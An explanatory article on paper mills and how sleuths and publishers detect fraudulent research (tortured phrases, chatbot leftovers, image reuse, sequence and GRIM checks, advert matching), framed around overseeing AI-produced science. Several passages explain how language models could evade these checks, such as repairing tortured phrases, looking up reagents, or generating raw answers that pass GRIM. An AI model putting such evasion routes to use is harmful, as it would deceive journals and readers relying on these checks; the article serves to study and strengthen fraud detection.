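# Detecting machine-generated fraudulent research, and what it teaches about overseeing AI-produced science

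## Paper mills, machine-written papers and what a screening test can tell

A paper mill is a business that sells researchers fabricated or low-quality scientific manuscripts, or places in their author lists. The first reports of the trade date from the 2010s, and it has since grown large. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in twenty years. Many of the methods that publishers and volunteers use to catch these papers rely on signs of carelessness, such as a nonsensical sentence or a photograph that appears in two unrelated studies. Large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, write fluent text for almost nothing and leave few of these signs. Journals therefore need to know how well the methods still work, as does anyone who will have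 to check AI-produced research in bulk, including research on AI safety.

### What a mill sells, and to whom

Paper mills usually sell a place in the author list of an article that someone else has written. For years, the only evidence of their prices was scattered anecdotes. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements that seven mills in seven countries posted on websites and Telegram channels between 2020 and 2026. The median asking price was $788 for first authorship and $420 for fifth authorship. Prices for first authorship ranged from $57 at an Indian mill to $5,631 at a Russian one. The Indian mill also offered textbook authorship, patents and a "national" award.

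Roughly 12,000 of the advertisements mention Scopus, a commercial index of journals. This suggests that customers are paying for articles in indexed journals, the only ones that many universities and ministries count. The figures are asking prices, though, and nobody knows how many places sold. The data also leave out China and Iran, both big centres of the trade. Sellers also deliberately mislead researchers. When the Russian mill noticed that researchers were watching its site, it added 17,763 fake contracts, more than twice the number of real ones.

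Buyers tend to be people who need a publication to advance their careers but have neither the training nor the money to do the research. According to Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you*, the earliest known customers were biomedical researchers in China who needed a paper to graduate or be promoted. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. The question was broad and the survey covered one group in one region, but the result shows that these practices were not confined to a few people there.

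### How a manuscript gets into print, and sometimes out again

When an author submits a manuscript to a journal, an editor decides whether to send it to peer reviewers. These are a few outside researchers, usually unpaid, who advise the editor to accept the manuscript, reject it or ask for changes. If someone finds serious problems after publication, the journal can retract the paper by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it.

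Peer review has never been good at detecting fraud, because reviewers check whether the conclusions follow from the results and mostly assume the results were actually obtained. Paper mills exploit weaknesses around the review process by submitting the same manuscript to several journals at once. They also suggest reviewers whose contact details lead back to the mill, as Murray (2026) describes in *The quiet crisis in academic publishing*. Richardson, Hong and colleagues describe brokers who know which editors will accept a batch of papers with little scrutiny.

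Much of the public fault-finding happens on PubPeer, a website where users comment on published papers. By February 2024 it held comments on about 105,000 articles. Very few of the comments are positive, and many came before a retraction. People who look for problems in papers call themselves sleuths, and most do it in their spare time. Retraction Watch, a non-profit news site, keeps a public database of retractions with a reason for each, such as "Paper Mill". The database had 64,457 entries in June 2025. Staff review every entry by hand, and Retraction Watch (2023) admitted to falling behind in 2023, when journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in a year for the first time. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly articles, took over the database that year and made the data free.

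### Hindawi

Most of that year's retractions came from Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, bought in January 2021. Hindawi's journals then launched a great many special issues, which are themed collections put together by a guest editor, often from outside the journal. The guest editor handles the submissions and decides which to accept, so a paper mill that is working with the guest editor, or acts as the guest editor under someone else's name, hardly needs to fool anyone else.

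Outsiders could see some of the warning signs. Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher and sleuth, investigated a Hindawi journal on wireless communications whose output had grown sharply. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022), he said that a tenfold increase in articles should worry any publisher. Hindawi's own integrity staff examined the reviews and found shared text, reviewers who answered extremely quickly, and a few individuals who reviewed a great deal, Retraction Watch (2022) reported. In September 2022 Wiley announced 511 retractions.

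In *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the publisher's notices to count 11,371 papers retracted in batches between November 2022 and March 2024. The papers came from 51 journals, and 99.7% had appeared in special issues. Seven guest editors account for more than 2,100 of them, although one of the seven names belonged to a doctoral student whose identity had been stolen. On average, the papers were accepted in 46 days and retracted 526 days after publication, which is a quick retraction by the field's standards.

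Most of the retraction notices follow a single template that lists signs of a problem, including incoherent text, irrelevant references, topics outside the journal's scope and manipulated peer review. New guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for publishers, allowed journals to investigate a whole batch at once instead of examining each paper in detail. Without that, the clean-up would probably have taken many years. But as a result, a notice is good evidence that someone rigged the publication process and much weaker evidence of what is wrong with any particular paper. Gao and colleagues point out that some authors may have answered an open call for papers without knowing that a mill was involved. Anyone who treats these retracted papers as known frauds, for instance to train a classifier, takes on the same uncertainty about each paper.

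Wiley put the lost revenue at $35–40 million in one fiscal year and dropped the Hindawi name, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). In May 2023 it closed four journals that it described as heavily compromised by mills. A year later it closed 19 more. Popular accounts usually blame the mills for those closures too, but Wiley told King (2024), in *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover*, that they were normal business. It said eleven of the titles had lost their place in the Web of Science index, and the other eight either published too little or overlapped with stronger Wiley journals. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an index drops a journal over its quality, and authors who need indexed publications then go elsewhere.

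Perhaps few people read the papers, which would have limited the harm they did. About 39% of the indexed ones had no citations, and the average was 2.4. Other paper-mill work is cited more widely. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, which are frequently cited in patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents. Journals elsewhere are still retracting papers. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reported that *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, retracted 119 in October 2026 alone.

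### Why the record interests people who worry about AI-produced science

About three quarters of the retracted Hindawi papers were published in 2022, and ChatGPT was only released at the end of that November, so fraud on this scale did not need a language model. But Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, argues that the marginal cost of a fraudulent paper is now heading towards zero while the cost of traditional peer review stays the same. Brian Perron, a professor of social work who has written about the mills, suspects that they already use AI for the writing and handle the administration themselves. Before AI could have had its full effect, Richardson, Hong and colleagues found that suspected mill papers were doubling every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retractions and 15 for the literature as a whole, though they concede that some of the growth may come from people looking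 harder. The same imbalance between producing and checking papers arises without fraud once AI systems can run a study and write it up with little human help. In the case of paper mills, production outpaced checking some years ago, and people have kept records of what they tried in response.

### Three questions

A paper can be AI-produced without being fraudulent. A reader might want to know at least three things about a paper: whether a machine wrote it, whether it is honest, and whether it is correct. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

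*Shining the Spotlight* (Nissen, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) warns medical writers about paper mills. In the disclosure section, the authors state that they used ChatGPT for editorial refinement and to structure one of the figures, and that they checked everything themselves. A perfect detector of machine text might correctly flag some of the article, but that result would not help anyone judge the authors' honesty.

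Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented the data for dozens of studies and lost his post in 2011. No language model was involved, so a detector of machine text would have passed every one of those papers. In a letter of self-justification, cited in *Addressing researcher fraud*, Stapel remarked that fraud is too easy because science has too few control mechanisms.

Honest work with AI can also be wrong. Nissen and colleagues cite the biology paper with an AI-generated figure of a rat with absurdly large genitals, which got past the authors, the editor and the reviewers before the journal retracted it. They treat it as a case of well-intentioned use. That error was easy to see, but it would be harder to spot one if an AI system ran a machine-learning experiment in which some of the test questions had slipped into the training data, then reported the score accurately. Nobody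 would have lied and the logs would match the paper, but the conclusion would be false. A fraudulent paper can also have a true conclusion, as when a mill makes up data for a well-established link between a gene and a cancer.

### Three kinds of check

An origin check is a test of who or what produced a paper. The familiar example is software that estimates whether a language model wrote the text, but searching for signs that a manuscript came from a known mill is also an origin check.

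A content check tests whether a paper's claims are possible and consistent, for example whether a reported average can occur with the given number of participants, or whether a cited article exists. It is easy to run because it requires only the paper and some general reference material, and a failure can be shown to the author. A pass is less informative than a failure, because a careful forger or a capable model can produce numbers that fit together.

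An evidence check traces the claims back to the data, code and logs behind them. It comes closest to testing whether the work took place as described, and it can also find honest mistakes, such as the leaked test questions, if someone looks in the right place. But it only works if those records are available. Of the retracted Hindawi papers, 2,530 carried the same sentence offering the data on request, and 967 stated that the study had used no data, though many papers with that statement contained original results. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, therefore want journals to treat data sharing as a frontline defence against misconduct. Shared data can also be fabricated, so sharing makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out.

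### Reading a flag

Three numbers describe the performance of any test that sorts papers into suspicious and unsuspicious. Sensitivity is the share of bad papers that the test flags, and specificity is the share of good papers that it does not flag. An editor with a flagged manuscript also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged papers that are bad. This value depends on how common bad papers are among all the papers tested, which people often overlook.

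Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 20 are fraudulent, and runs a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The test catches 18 of the 20 frauds. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest manuscripts (5%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

So 18 of 67 flags are right, or 27%. Nearly three out of four flagged authors have done nothing wrong, and this with a test that sounds excellent. In general, with *p* for the share of bad papers:

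positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Scancar and colleagues cite reports that bad papers make up 2% to 46% of submissions, depending on the journal. The example above uses 2%. If one manuscript in seven comes from a mill, the upper figure some publishers report, then 75% of the papers the same test flags are mill papers. If 46% of manuscripts do, the figure rises to 94%. A tool that works well at a journal where mills submit many papers may therefore be nearly useless, or even harmful, at a journal they ignore.

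When 2% of papers are fraudulent, a test that catches 18 frauds can raise only 2 false flags among 980 honest papers if nine in ten flags are to be correct. That requires a specificity of 99.8%. If specificity instead stays at its original level and the mills learn to remove whatever the test responds to, so that sensitivity drops to 30%, the test would still raise 49 false flags but only 6 correct ones, and 11% of its flags would be right. The editor would see 55 flags instead of 67 and might well conclude that fraud had gone down.

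One way to reduce false accusations is to run a second test on the flagged papers. With the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, it would again flag about 16 of the 18 frauds but only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest papers, raising the share of correct flags to 87%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests respond to awkward English, an honest paper written in awkward English will probably fail both.

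## What sleuths find in single papers

A test like the one in the example gives an editor a list of papers to check, most of them honest. A sleuth who then reads one closely looks for stronger evidence, such as a detail that an honest study could hardly contain. Sleuths have collected many such details over the past twenty years, and some come close to proving fraud.

Many of the clues sleuths find in single papers are by-products of the software that wrote or reworded the text, and they disappear when forgers switch to other software. Other clues arise because nobody ran the experiment, so the authors had to make up pictures, reagents and averages. A better writing tool doesn't supply the missing experiment, so these clues are more likely to last, though some are less durable than they look.

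### Nonsense generators

In 2005 a conference accepted a paper written by SCIgen, a program that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made as a spoof. SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with text. One rule offers a choice of sentence frames with gaps, other rules offer words or further frames to fill each gap, and the program picks at random until no gaps remain. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes the output as random keywords spliced into fixed sentence structures, with random graphics and references added. Mathgen does the same for mathematics.

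Only the words in the gaps vary, so the wording around them can be used to find generated papers. In *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022) describe searching Dimensions, a commercial database that indexes the full text of papers, for characteristic passages from the grammars. They call these passages fingerprints. The public list, the Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, includes "operator error alone cannot account for these results" for SCIgen. Real mathematicians also write "this is trivial", so most Mathgen entries combine three stock phrases, and a paper must contain all three to match.

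*Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. About one in six of the papers its method flagged was a false positive, but anyone who reads a flagged paper can tell. A SCIgen paper's text is meaningless, so there was no study, and the only innocent explanation is the occasional hoax meant to expose a careless journal. Publishers had formally retracted only 12 of the 243 papers and quietly removed another 34. The other 197 were still available, some of them for sale. In some of the papers, fraudsters had edited the bibliography to cite genuine papers, presumably to raise those papers' citation counts.

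A forger with a chatbot has no reason to use SCIgen, and the number of known SCIgen papers has hardly grown. The Problematic Paper Screener listed 264 in October 2021, and Cabanac (2025), in *Problematic Paper Screener*, put the total at a little over 280 three years later.

### Tortured phrases

Plagiarism checkers mostly compare strings of words with earlier texts, so a plagiarist can evade them by changing enough words. Websites known as text spinners do this automatically with a thesaurus. One of them, Spinbot, rewrites up to 10,000 characters at a time for free. Spinners replace words one at a time, even in technical terms, so "random forest", a statistical method, can become "arbitrary timberland".

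In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave these substitutes their name. Their examples include "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "flag to clamor" for signal to noise and "leftover vitality" for remaining energy. When they entered the standard terms into Spinbot, a paraphrasing tool, they got the tortured versions back, which leaves little doubt that such tools can produce these phrases.

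A search for thirty of the phrases led them to *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal, where they read several papers closely. One paper, about nursing after heart-valve replacement, contains a diagram of a water-leak detector and a garbled copy of its description from an electronics website. Another, on logistics, contains a rewritten version of someone else's abstract in which CNN, short for convolutional neural network, has become "Cable News Network". A third cites articles that nobody can find. These findings are much stronger evidence than the odd phrases, especially where the sleuths could print the original next to the altered copy.

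The journal's editing also looked suspect. The median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 in early 2021. Cabanac and colleagues ran abstracts from the quickly accepted papers through a detector for text by GPT-2, an early language model, and 81% scored 0.9 or more out of 1. Only 3% of Elsevier abstracts in general scored that high. But so did 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts that the team had put through Google Translate, so the detector was evidently responding to translation as well as to text from language models. The team warned that hints alone do not mean misconduct and asked for an investigation of the individual papers.

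Honest authors can produce a tortured phrase too. Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *Copy Editors Can Play a Role in the Detection and Elimination of "Tortured Phrases"*, imagines a novice who gets "substantial metals" from an online translator and doesn't know that the field calls them heavy metals. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, thinks tortured phrases have another source, because researchers who write awkward English still tend to know the technical terms of their own field. That seems right for a paper with ten such phrases, but a single phrase is weak evidence of fraud.

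### Searching 130 million papers

Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches about 130 million publications every week. The list of tortured phrases grew from 276 in October 2021 to more than 7,000 in May 2025 and more than 8,000 by early 2026. In *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), Cabanac treats the phrases as tips that point to a suspect paper, which a person then has to assess.

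Many of the phrases are nearly useless on their own. "Brain organization" is a tortured form of "neural network", but it is also a real topic in neuroscience, and it matches 25,353 papers. The Problematic Paper Screener's 'Tortured Phrases' Detector therefore shows only papers with at least five listed phrases, or with one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor". Under this rule, the detector shows 3% of the papers that have any match. The rule makes it more specific but less sensitive, since a paper with four moderately odd phrases stays off the list.

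The search also depends on how the database indexes text. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, presented by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues at the Peer Review Congress, describes an alternative that uses regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that matches a family of word sequences, such as two words with up to three others between them. Publishers can run this detector on their own files without a subscription to Dimensions.

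The team tried the new version on Hindawi articles from 2020 to 2022. It flagged 2,455 of them, 1,948 of which the Screener had also flagged. Of the first 200 results the team checked, 100 were true positives, meaning only that both versions found listed phrases in the same article. Another 48 were false positives caused by the way the database indexes and handles queries. The new version had missed the other 52 papers, partly because it skipped figures, tables and references. The team was comparing two search methods and did not establish how many of the papers were fraudulent.

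Phrase lists work less well in fields with looser vocabulary. Clausse, Badalova and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, looked instead for abbreviations that no longer match the words beside them, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". Their software flagged 9,322 documents in a German repository of social science texts. When they published, they had checked 5,048 of these by hand and found five new suspect documents. Most of the 5,048 were false alarms, such as the English name of a French institute followed by its French abbreviation. Even a sensible rule produces almost only false alarms when the fault it looks for is this rare.

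A fixed list also misses phrases that nobody has reported yet. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, used a language model to find word sequences that are improbable in their context. Their best method found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test set, and 61% of its suggestions were right. Experts can use these suggestions as a list of candidates to check, but the method is much too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone.

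### Why chatbots leave fewer tortured phrases

In October 2025 the publisher Sage retracted a 2022 paper on heart disease in which "heart failure" had become "cardiovascular breakdown". The retraction notice attributed such "tortured phrases" to a large language model. According to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer than LLMs*, Sage corrected the notice after Cabanac objected that the paper was older than ChatGPT and that his team could reproduce tortured phrases with the paraphrasing tool Spinbot but not with language models.

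A language model can produce tortured phrases on request. Besançon had one replace every word of an abstract with a synonym, and "visualization research" became "visual analytics inquiry". But someone who wants to disguise copied text can ask for a natural paraphrase instead, and the model will normally leave the technical terms unchanged.

Chatbots can also repair text that a spinner has already damaged. Teixeira da Silva cites "provisional evidence", from a short article he co-wrote, that ChatGPT can turn tortured phrases back into standard terms. He suggests that journals might use it for copy-editing, but only after far more testing. Although the evidence is slight, current models can easily do this, and a paper mill could use them to fix a manuscript before submitting it. The text would still be stolen, but it would no longer contain the tortured phrases that pointed to the theft.

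Smaller and older models did badly at this task. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, tested SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, on 300 pairs of tortured and original sentences. SciBERT alone restored none of the original terms, while a system that could also look up the source text restored 23.67%. The look-up is more useful to a sleuth than the restored terms, because it can find the document that the plagiarist copied.

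Each phrase the team adds to its list of tortured phrases can still turn up articles from years ago, so the number of flagged papers can keep rising long after mills stop using spinners. A drop in newly published cases might only mean that mills have switched to chatbots. Journals had retracted only about 2,900 of the 18,582 flagged papers that Clausse and colleagues counted in early 2025. Cabanac thinks language models may one day produce tortured phrases unprompted if enough papers containing them are published.

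### Chatbot leftovers

Authors who paste a chatbot's answer into a manuscript without reading it sometimes leave in text that shows where it came from. One example is "Regenerate response", which was the label of a button beneath ChatGPT's answers. Other leftovers come from the answer itself, such as "as an AI language model" or a warning about the date of the chatbot's last update.

Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots, checked each result by hand and analysed the first 500 examples. In 55%, the chatbot referred to itself as "I" or "my", and 49% mentioned a knowledge cutoff. Almost a third contained "Certainly, here" or something close to it. The best-known case is a paper on lithium batteries whose introduction opens with "a possible introduction for your topic", which the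 journal retracted. *Medicine*, an established journal, published an article on HIV that advises readers three times to look for more recent literature.

A leftover shows that part of the text came from a chatbot and that no author, reviewer or editor read that part carefully. It doesn't show that the data are false. Most journals require authors to declare chatbot use, so a paper with a leftover and no declaration normally breaks the rules. Publishers corrected very few of the 500 papers. One journal issued an erratum for an article on COVID-19 but left the chatbot's sentence in place.

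Counts of leftover chatbot phrases need some care. A search described in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* found "as of my last knowledge update" once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so many of those papers probably either are dated too early or are about language models, which the search could not exclude. Glynn also ran into the dating problem, with about 7% of the 500 papers having publication dates before 2022.

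An author can find and remove this clue by reading the text once. An AI system that writes the manuscript file directly doesn't copy a button label at all. Liang and colleagues (2025) note that many other uses of language models are too subtle to identify in a single paper.

### Reused and altered images

Biomedical papers often present results as photographs, such as western blots, which show proteins as dark bands on a pale background. A forger who never ran the experiment still needs a picture, and the easiest option is to reuse an old one. Besançon describes authors who rotate or crop the copy so that nobody will recognise it.

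Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, is the best-known person who finds such copies by eye. She examined 20,621 papers from 40 journals for *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), written with Casadevall and Fang. About 3.8% had problematic figures, and at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The simplest kind of duplication is the same panel used twice under different labels. In other cases someone has shifted or flipped the copy, or has cloned bands or cells within one image. Splicing means joining strips from different blots so that they look like one. It tends to show as a sudden vertical break in the background. Many journals allow splicing if the authors mark the join.

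If images labelled as two separate experiments show the same specks of dust and the same smudged edge, at least one of the labels must be wrong. The image alone rarely shows who was responsible, or why. Someone who handles hundreds of similar files can easily insert the wrong one, but a band cloned three times within one blot is very hard to explain as an accident. In a cruder case of reuse, Cabanac and colleagues found the same block diagram in a paper on pancreatitis in infants and a paper on sports injuries. It came from a Spanish doctoral thesis on video coding, and one of its labels was still in Spanish.

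Software such as Imagetwin now helps find reused images, and other researchers have measured its accuracy in controlled tests. But reuse is a clue only because convincing new images used to be hard to make. An image generator can draw a blot that has never appeared anywhere else, so there is no earlier copy to match. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* mentions misspelled labels such as "testtomcels" in the rat figure from the previous section, but newer image generators usually spell labels correctly. So although forgers reuse images because they have no experiment, reuse may fade as a clue almost as quickly as tortured phrases.

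### Reagents that could not have worked

Many papers on cancer genes report that switching off a gene made tumour cells grow more slowly. A common method uses a short strand of RNA whose sequence of letters matches the gene, and the paper normally prints the sequence. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney, and Cyril Labbé developed a program called Seek & Blastn to check these sequences. It extracts each sequence and its stated purpose, then runs the sequence through BLAST, a public search tool for genetic sequences. Sometimes a strand that should target one gene matches a different one or none. In other papers, a control strand that should match no human gene matches one. A person then checks the result, because the program can misread the text.

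Byrne's group used it to screen more than 11,700 papers for *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (Park, West and colleagues, 2022), and confirmed 712 with at least one wrong sequence. If the printed sequence is the one used, the experiment could not have worked as described. The error could be innocent, such as a typo or a sequence copied from someone else's mistaken paper, but this is less plausible when one paper contains several wrong sequences or when supposedly unrelated teams print the same wrong one.

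Cell lines, the populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for decades, allow a similar check. Most problems with them are honest mistakes. HeLa cells, which come from a cervical cancer, grow so vigorously that they have overrun many other cultures, and researchers have unknowingly published results on HeLa cells as if they were liver or stomach cells. Cell lines that don't seem to exist are more suspicious. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), also from Byrne's group, found 235 papers that treated one or more of seven unverifiable names as independent cell lines. One of them, BGC-803, seems to combine the names of two catalogued lines, BGC-823 and MGC-803. A misspelling would explain the name, but not a paper that describes experiments on BGC-803 as a separate line alongside the real ones. The Screener's list includes "aneurysm cells", with the comment that no such cell line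 exists and a count of 579 papers.

A language model that writes a methods section from memory may well produce a plausible sequence that matches nothing, so this clue doesn't depend on old software. But BLAST and the cell-line catalogues are public, and an AI agent that can use them can correct its mistakes before anyone sees the paper. Passing the check would then show only that someone had looked up the reagents, not that the laboratory ever owned them.

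### Averages that cannot occur

The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean of whole-number answers is possible, using only the mean and the number of people who answered. Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced it in *The GRIM Test* (2016); the letters stand for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose 20 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean, which is that total divided by 20, must be a multiple of 0.05. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45, and 70 gives 3.50. A reported mean of 3.47 would require a total of 69.4, which whole numbers cannot add up to.

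So something in the report is wrong, but not necessarily the mean. If one person skipped the question, 19 answers totaling 66 would give a mean of 3.474, which rounds to 3.47. The authors would then have misreported the number of answers but made up nothing.

The size of the group determines how much the test can detect. If a group has *n* people, with *n* below 100, and its mean is reported to two decimal places, only *n* of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur. An invented mean therefore has about an *n*/100 chance of passing, which is 20% for a group of 20. Five independently invented means for groups of that size would all pass about once in 3,000 times. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test detects nothing. The same happens with 20 people if each person's score is the average of five whole-number answers, because the mean is then calculated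 from 100 answers.

Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology papers, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible mean. They obtained the data for nine papers and found a reporting error in every one, but only two needed extensive corrections. The test is therefore good at finding errors, though most of them may be due to carelessness.

A forger who makes up the averages can easily fail the test, as can a chatbot that fills in a table of results with no data behind it. But a forger will always pass by having a program invent 20 individual answers and then calculating their mean. Current models can write such a program in seconds, and the standard deviations and significance tests it calculates will also match the invented answers.

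### From one paper to the whole literature

The best individual cases don't depend on statistics such as false positive rates. A reader can compare the heart-valve paper with the description of the leak detector and see that one copies the other. Journals can act on this kind of evidence. According to Cabanac, the Screener has been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions.

Adding up these cases does not give the rate of fraud, because sleuths find only what they have a method for, in the places they can search. Publishers withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers in 2014, but Nature (2014) reported that Labbé could not be sure he had found them all, because he could not automatically download everything in the subscription databases. Cabanac and Labbé later searched systematically and estimated the prevalence of SCIgen papers in computing at 75 per million, but this covers only one obsolete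 program. Bik's 3.8% likewise covers only duplication that a skilled person can see, which includes honest mistakes and leaves out forgeries that such a person cannot detect.

Fraud that leaves none of these traces hardly appears in the case reports, so the reports can't show how common it is. The psychologist Diederik Stapel's invented studies had no blots to copy and no gene sequences to get wrong. Reviewers accepted his papers for years, and junior researchers in his own department eventually reported the fraud.

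## Investigations of who sells papers and authorship

A paper can pass every test of its text, images and numbers even if someone sold places on its author list. Paper mills advertise to find customers, and their adverts often give the title of a paper that has not been published yet. An investigator who saves the advert can look for the paper later. Other investigators look for combinations of editors, authors and citations that occur too often to be chance.

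### From an advert to a paper

Anna Abalkina, a social scientist at the Free University of Berlin, studied the Russian company International Publisher LLC, which listed its offers on a public website. A Russian journalist had already documented a test purchase from the company. That paper, published in 2019, described a survey of students in Omsk. None of its authors lived or worked in that region or specialised in education, and some of them confirmed that they had paid for their places.

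The company kept the journal's name secret until a customer paid, but its offers gave the paper's topic, the number of places for sale, the journal's country or region and a rough publication date. Abalkina (2021), in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, searched for 1,009 advertised titles and then compared the other details. In her example, which uses invented titles, an offer lists four places on a paper about teaching supply-chain logistics, due in a European journal in 2020. Two papers from 2020 closely match its title. She would accept the one with four authors in a German journal and reject the one with seven authors in a Venezuelan journal.

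She identified 434 papers this way, and the final version of the study raised the number to at least 451. Of the 434, 44% matched the offer in title, year, number of authors and country, and another 41% matched in three of these. Among the papers with three matches or fewer, the supporting evidence included a similar abstract for 47% and a coauthor's country for 33%. Over nearly three years, the company offered places on about 2,000 papers, and its asking prices for all the places totaled $6.5 million.

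The extra details are necessary because titles can match by coincidence, especially in narrow fields, as Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021) warned in a separate investigation of the same company. Mills also copy topics from published articles, so an honest paper can share its title with a later advert. One Russian mill posted fake contracts to mislead researchers, using titles derived from real articles. Anyone who matched on titles alone could have accused the people who wrote those articles. Richardson and colleagues could identify the fake contracts only because these had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

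Buyers choose their places independently, and this shows in the author lists. Abalkina describes a chemical engineering paper by authors from an economics university and a medical university. Only about 2% of the papers had a single author, compared with 16% of papers by Russian researchers in general. An editor would have trouble noticing any of this, because 98 of the 152 legitimate journals had published just one of the papers. But some editors seem to have been involved. The company advertised ten papers for one special issue, and Abalkina found nine of them in the same issue of an educational technology journal. Other offers reserved an author's place for an editor of the journal.

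### The IEEE conferences

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, sponsors more than 2,000 conferences a year, which produce about 350,000 papers. In parts of computing and engineering, conference papers matter more than journal articles.

Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues collected more than 4,000 offers from over 200 channels on Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook for *Opening Pandora's box* (2026). They matched these to IEEE conference papers with partly automated methods and checked the results by hand. The team had expected about a hundred offers, according to its member Yagmur Ozturk in *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés* (Berroir, 2026). The first version of the study, in April 2026, identified 1,720 papers in 286 conference proceedings. By August, the team had matched 2,062 of the 4,407 titles it had found in adverts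 to papers in 366 proceedings.

*数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (李, 2026) describes a Facebook advert that offered first authorship of a paper on managing soil fertility for $87 and fifth authorship for $64. Across all the adverts, first authorship cost between $43 and $400.

At the worst-affected conference, matched papers made up 23.51% of the total. IEEE has stressed that the papers it retracted are less than 0.06% of its conference papers over six years. Both figures can be true because the sales were concentrated in a few places. Of the 109 conferences with at least five matched papers, 95 took place in India, and more than 90% of the matched papers had at least one author there. Many mills operate in India, where students and staff are under pressure to publish. Local organisers under contract ran many of the conferences with matched papers, and IEEE usually checked their peer review only after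 a problem had come up.

The matched papers also have authors from an unusual variety of institutions and citations that show signs of manipulation. Many have exactly six authors, as do up to 73% of all papers at some IEEE conferences. Abalkina suspects this is because IEEE's web pages in effect limit the number of visible names, so nobody wants to buy a seventh author slot. Six authors is normal for a single paper, so the pattern can help investigators choose which conferences to examine, but it is almost useless for judging an individual author.

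As of August, IEEE had retracted only 66 of the 2,062 papers. In late October it retracted 1,417 conference papers at once, which research-integrity experts described as the largest single batch by an academic publisher, according to *创纪录的撤稿* (王, 2026). That brought the total to 1,622 of the 2,062, or 79%. A publisher can compare an advert with a paper without reanalysing any data, which probably made it easier for IEEE to act so quickly.

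IEEE wrote in its notices that the papers may have been sold. This concerns their authorship, and the results in a sold paper could still be real. International Publisher claimed that it also approached established researchers and sold places in the author lists of their good manuscripts. Nobody can work out from the matches how much fraud there is at IEEE conferences. The team probably missed many adverts, because sellers often delete them within weeks or months. More than half of the advertised titles had no match, and those papers may never have found buyers, or may have been published elsewhere or under another title.

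### Editors who accept too many bad papers

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, looked for fraud among the people who accept papers. *PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each article. It had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702 of them, or about one in 400. For each of 18,329 editors, the team calculated how many retractions to expect by chance, based on the number of articles the editor accepted each year and the retraction rate among that year's articles. At the average rate, an editor who had accepted 100 articles would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of five or more retractions. Among thousands of editors, some will have unusually many retractions by luck alone, so the team set its threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged editors to 5%.

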